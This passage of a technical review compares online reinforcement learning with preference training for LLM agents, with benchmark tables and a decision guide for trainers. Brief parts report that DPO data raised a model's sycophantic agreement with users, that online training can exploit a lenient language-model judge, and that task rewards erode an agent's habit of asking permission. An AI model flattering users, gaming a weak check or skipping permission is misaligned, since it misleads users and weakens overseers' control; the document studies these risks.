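PPO did slightly better than SFT on WebShop but very poorly on ALFWorld. Song and colleagues attribute the poor result to the instability of reinforcement learning, which they say ALFWorld's pass-or-fail reward made worse. Newer results make these scores a poor guide to what PPO can do. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *T2SPO*, list ALFWorld success rates of 54.4% for PPO and 72.8% for GRPO with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement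 Learning* (2026) lists 80.4% for PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model. PPO can therefore work with a pass-or-fail reward. The newer studies used different models and training recipes, so they don't show that PPO would have beaten ETO on Llama-2.

The 2026 comparison by Chen and Yuille used GRPO as the online baseline. The scores are averages over three runs with Qwen3.5 models.

| Model size | StableToolBench, GRPO (%) | StableToolBench, Agentic-DPO (%) | τ-bench retail, GRPO (%) | τ-bench retail, Agentic-DPO (%) |
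|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 85.0 | 90.9 | 32.1 | 35.2 |
| 4 billion | 86.4 | 91.3 | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| 9 billion | 88.6 | 94.1 | 40.0 | 41.4 |

Agentic-DPO's lead of 1.4 points on τ-bench at the largest size is well below its standard error of about 2.5 points. Its leads of 3.1 points at the smaller sizes are a little over twice their standard errors. So the two methods performed about equally well on the largest model, and Agentic-DPO probably did better on the smaller ones.

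The difference in time per update is much clearer. For the 9-billion-parameter model on τ-bench, an Agentic-DPO update took 1.6 times as long as an SFT update, while a GRPO update took 13.6 times as long because it needed new conversations. Total training time also depends on how many updates each method makes. Chen and Yuille attribute the 1.6 to processing two actions instead of one, so the figure may exclude the time spent sampling the rejected actions.

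GRPO's weaker results on StableToolBench partly reflect the setup. Each group had only four attempts, and Chen and Yuille note that in many groups every attempt scored the same, which gave the agent nothing to learn from. Larger groups would have reduced this problem but required more compute. With the largest model, plain imitation of reformatted demonstrations also beat GRPO, scoring 92.2%, so good demonstrations may be unusually effective on this benchmark.

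### A comparison by developers of an online method

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) introduces LOOP, an online method, and compares it with preference methods. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model than most such studies use, on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code.

| Method | AppWorld tasks completed (%) |
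|---|---|
| RFT | 47.9 |
| Expert iteration (RFT repeated over several rounds) | 58.3 |
| DPO on pairs from tree search | 57.0 |
| DMPO on the agent's own fresh attempts | 59.0 |
| PPO with a critic | 50.8 |
| GRPO | 58.0 |
| LOOP | 71.3 |

The preference methods scored about the same as GRPO and clearly higher than PPO with a critic. Only LOOP beat the preference methods by a wide margin. The three online methods differ from one another by up to 20 points, so grouping methods as online or offline is too coarse. Expert iteration also matched the preference methods without using any failed attempts, which suggests that refreshing the data helped about as much here as contrasting good attempts with bad ones.

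LOOP is a version of PPO without a critic. It compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same task and, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. That division gives more weight to rare results, including isolated failures, which are often just bad luck. If an agent fails once in eight attempts, the failure has an advantage of −2.47 under GRPO and −1 under LOOP. If it fails four times, each failure has an advantage of −0.94 under GRPO and −0.57 under LOOP. GRPO therefore gives the single failure 2.6 times the weight of each of the four failures, while LOOP gives it 1.75 times the weight.

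LOOP's developers had more reason to tune their own method than the baselines, and so did Chen and Yuille with Agentic-DPO. Each team's method came first in its own test, and neither team tested the other's. Results therefore deserve more weight when they go against a team's interest, as when preference methods matched GRPO in a study that promotes online learning.

The same pattern appears in long mathematical and scientific reasoning, where Xiong, Payani and Fekri report that training on refreshed step-level pairs outperformed reinforcement learning on final answers. But their system also added a separate planning module, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs. They also measured how PPO update time grows with response length. Long attempts slow training because each takes longer to produce and gives no feedback until it ends.

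### Why fresh attempts help

Researchers disagree about why training on fresh samples usually beats training on a fixed dataset. The gap is puzzling because, in theory, RLHF and DPO can reach the same solution from the same comparisons, and scoring new text with a reward model adds no information beyond those comparisons.

The 2025 study by Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training using the same DPO loss for both. They started with an SFT model that summarises Reddit posts and trained a reward model on the same human comparisons that offline DPO used. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a preference pair. Both versions used the same settings and number of updates. Over three runs, GPT-4o rated the online version's summaries clearly better. Online training also improved a model that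 had already gone through offline DPO, without any new human labels.

#### Data coverage

One explanation for the gap is that DPO doesn't restrain behaviour missing from its dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt it explains everything. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without a reference policy. They also point out that both versions in their experiment used the same form of regularisation.

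That last reply is weaker than it looks. The online pairs came from the policy itself, so the same formula applied the restraint in more relevant places. The experiment shows that the formula alone doesn't cause the gap, but it doesn't rule out coverage as a cause.

#### Easier optimisation

Another proposal is that fresh samples make it easier for training to find a good policy, even if they contain no new information. Swamy and colleagues tested a version of this by adding more posts, which nearly tripled the number of online pairs but barely improved the summaries. This is evidence against the idea that more redundant examples help, though the result could differ on another task.

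They also tested whether reward models do better because they can learn from more varied data. They replaced the human dataset with summaries from the SFT model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. Online training still improved the model trained with offline DPO, so varied data can't be the whole explanation.

#### Judging is easier than acting

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that good work is easier to recognise than to produce, which makes a reward model easier to learn than a policy. Their evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one did no better.

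In their maze example, a reward model needs only some routes that reach the exit without passing through a wall, marked as better than other routes, to learn what counts as success, while a model learning a good policy directly needs examples that show the best direction at every junction. The example carries over well to web agents, since recognising the right purchase takes much less knowledge than choosing well on every page that might lead to it.

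The experiments behind this argument used small models and one kind of short text. Swamy and colleagues fairly describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

#### New information from the environment

The puzzle is less severe for agents that a program can score. When an agent tries a new route through a website and the environment reports whether it worked, the trainer gets information that no existing comparison contained. Coverage, easier judging and new information can then all be reasons to prefer fresh attempts.

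Fresh attempts also let an agent practise recovering from its own mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found strong evidence of this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared the trained model's actions with the original model's in the same states. They used a grid-crossing game called FrozenLake and a multi-turn programming task, both of which allow every action to be scored.

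| Comparison | FrozenLake (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model chose better, all kinds | 42.8 | 46.8 |
| States where the trained model chose better, after an inserted error | 65.7 | 67.3 |
| Tasks completed after an inserted error, original model | 38.6 | 22.9 |
| Tasks completed after an inserted error, trained model | 51.3 | 38.5 |

In ordinary states, the trained model's choices were no better than the original's, and on average slightly worse, but the trained model was much better at recovering after something had gone wrong. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

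With a tight limit on turns, the trained model's lead shrank or reversed on some tasks. Accurate scores for each step largely fixed the problem on FrozenLake, but most real tasks have no such scores. Zhu and colleagues propose varying the turn limit during training, which improved results across different limits. They measured the gain from online learning over the original model but didn't test DPO, so the study doesn't show how much online learning adds to training on preference pairs.

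#### PPO against DPO

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) summarises a direct comparison in which PPO beat DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. On competition programming, PPO substantially beat DPO even when DPO's preference pairs were refreshed. The paper attributes this to DPO's lack of feedback on intermediate steps, which matters most when the reward comes only at the end.

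A defender of DPO could reply that step-level pairs provide that feedback, and that DMPO with fresh attempts did better than PPO on AppWorld. Swamy and colleagues add that comparing PPO with offline DPO changes both the optimiser and the data, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. The evidence for using fresh attempts is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular algorithm.

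### What developers do now

Preference training is still a standard stage in training some open models, usually between SFT and online reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is online training on tasks where a program can check the answer. Tülu 3, an earlier open project, uses the same order.

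To test whether DPO was worth keeping, the Olmo team ran 1,000 steps of RLVR from both the SFT and DPO versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Starting from the DPO model gave consistently better results. The test was not perfectly controlled, because the DPO model had received extra training and each run used problems filtered to suit its own starting point. It also measured general abilities, not long agent tasks.

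Preference pairs may still help a model that can gain nothing more from imitating good examples. In the same report, the Olmo team paired responses with worse ones from a weaker model, and DPO on these pairs produced strong gains over the SFT model. The gains depended on the contrast between the two responses.

This stage can also introduce unwanted behaviour. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO data contained 125,000 pairs of the kind just described, another 125,000 pairs chosen with the help of GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled, and RLVR did not remove the increase. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced a smaller increase than training only on the pairs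 with a weaker model's responses. Checking whether answers are correct does little to discourage such a habit, so trainers should test for unwanted behaviour before moving on to the next stage.

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it described light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta said that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much and limit its exploration during reinforcement learning, especially in reasoning, coding and mathematics. The Olmo result suggests instead that DPO before reinforcement learning can help. They can both be right, because a preference stage could either improve the attempts that reinforcement learning starts from or make them too alike.

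Many agent developers leave out preference training. He and colleagues trained their Minecraft agent with SFT, then GRPO on single actions, then GRPO on whole tasks. They added the last stage because the single-action stage had made the agent favour some kinds of action too strongly, which limited its exploration. *Terrarium* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models with GRPO in 275 artificial app environments containing 13,344 tasks. Scores rose by an average of 18.3 percentage points on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and by 10.9 on AppWorld.

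One reason for this preference, given in *Turn-PPO* (2025), is that good step-by-step supervision for complex interactions is hard to obtain. It is often easier to write a program that checks the final result than to build a dataset of well-chosen actions. The paper also argues that GRPO's estimates become unstable over many turns, and returns to PPO with a critic that evaluates whole turns instead of single tokens. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization* and *T2SPO* likewise try to assign credit to individual steps more accurately. Much of the recent work on online methods therefore addresses the same difficulty as step-level preference pairs.

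Preference pairs also remain useful for repairing a specific fault. *DeLoop* (2026) deals with agents that repeat an action they have already taken and get the same result. In a set of programming tasks, summarising the history to save space raised the rate of such loops from 29.0% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B. In each preference pair, the repeated action is rejected and the action that later broke the loop is preferred. The labels come from the loop, so no one has to score the task's outcome.

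### A decision guide

A sensible first step is to run the SFT agent about ten times on each of a sample of training tasks. If it never succeeds on most of them, RFT and GRPO have little to train on, and the trainer needs demonstrations, a stronger model to suggest actions, or easier tasks. If the agent succeeds sometimes, RFT is the simplest baseline because it needs only the successes and ordinary SFT software. A preference method that can't beat a few rounds of RFT isn't worth its extra complexity.

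#### Cost of the environment

Online training needs many attempts. Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues ran 150 GRPO updates with eight attempts per task and a batch size of 16. If the batch size counts tasks, that makes 19,200 attempts, compared with 3,321 for one round of ETO on ALFWorld. If each attempt takes five minutes and 100 copies of the environment run in parallel, collecting the attempts takes 16 hours for GRPO and just under 3 hours for ETO.

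In a fast simulation, the difference may not matter, and online learning is a good choice. With live services, slow test suites or paid interfaces, fixed pairs or a few rounds of refreshed pairs are more practical. Building a simulation first, as the Terrarium developers did, moves much of the work and expense to the start, which is worthwhile if the agent will train for a long time. The simulation must resemble the real service closely enough for the skills to transfer.

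#### States the agent can return to

CSO and similar methods need an environment that can restart a task from the middle. GRPO only needs to start the same task several times under the same conditions. Even this can be impossible on a live site, where the agent may buy the last item in stock on its first attempt. When tasks cannot be repeated, the trainer can still build fixed preference pairs from demonstrations and recorded attempts.

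#### Coverage of the demonstrations

Chen and Yuille themselves say that tasks requiring exploration far beyond the demonstrations may benefit more from online interaction than from Agentic-DPO. The trainer can identify such tasks by reading the agent's failures. If the agent usually fails on a page that the demonstrations also visit, step-level pairs can address the mistake directly. If it fails on pages the demonstrations never reach, it needs to learn from its own attempts, through either refreshed pairs or online learning.

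The limit on turns also matters. An agent that can take many turns and undo its errors benefits from learning to recover, but one that sends payments or deletes records has to get individual actions right. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that online training on final outcomes alone teaches this poorly. Step-level pairs target individual actions, though no study has yet compared the two methods on irreversible actions.

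#### Quality of the outcome check

Of the three methods, online reinforcement learning gains the most from an accurate check of the agent's work and does the most damage with a faulty one. If the check is dependable, such as a well-written unit test or a full comparison of the final database, the agent can train against it for a long time. If the only judge is a language model that accepts many failed attempts, it is safer to collect one batch of attempts, have people check a sample of the labels, and train briefly on the clearest preference pairs. If the judge still agrees with people on new attempts, collecting new pairs from those attempts is a reasonable next step.

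#### Goals that no score captures

Tone, tact, when to refuse and when to ask a question are hard for a program to score, but people can often say which of two attempts handled them better, so preference pairs are the natural choice for these goals. A trainer who wants both good conduct and a high success rate can use pairs for conduct and online learning for tasks that a program can check. The order of the two stages is worth testing in a small experiment, since the Olmo and Llama developers reached different conclusions about it. Whichever stage comes last, the trainer should repeat the conduct tests after it, because a reward for finishing the task gives the agent no reason to keep asking permission.
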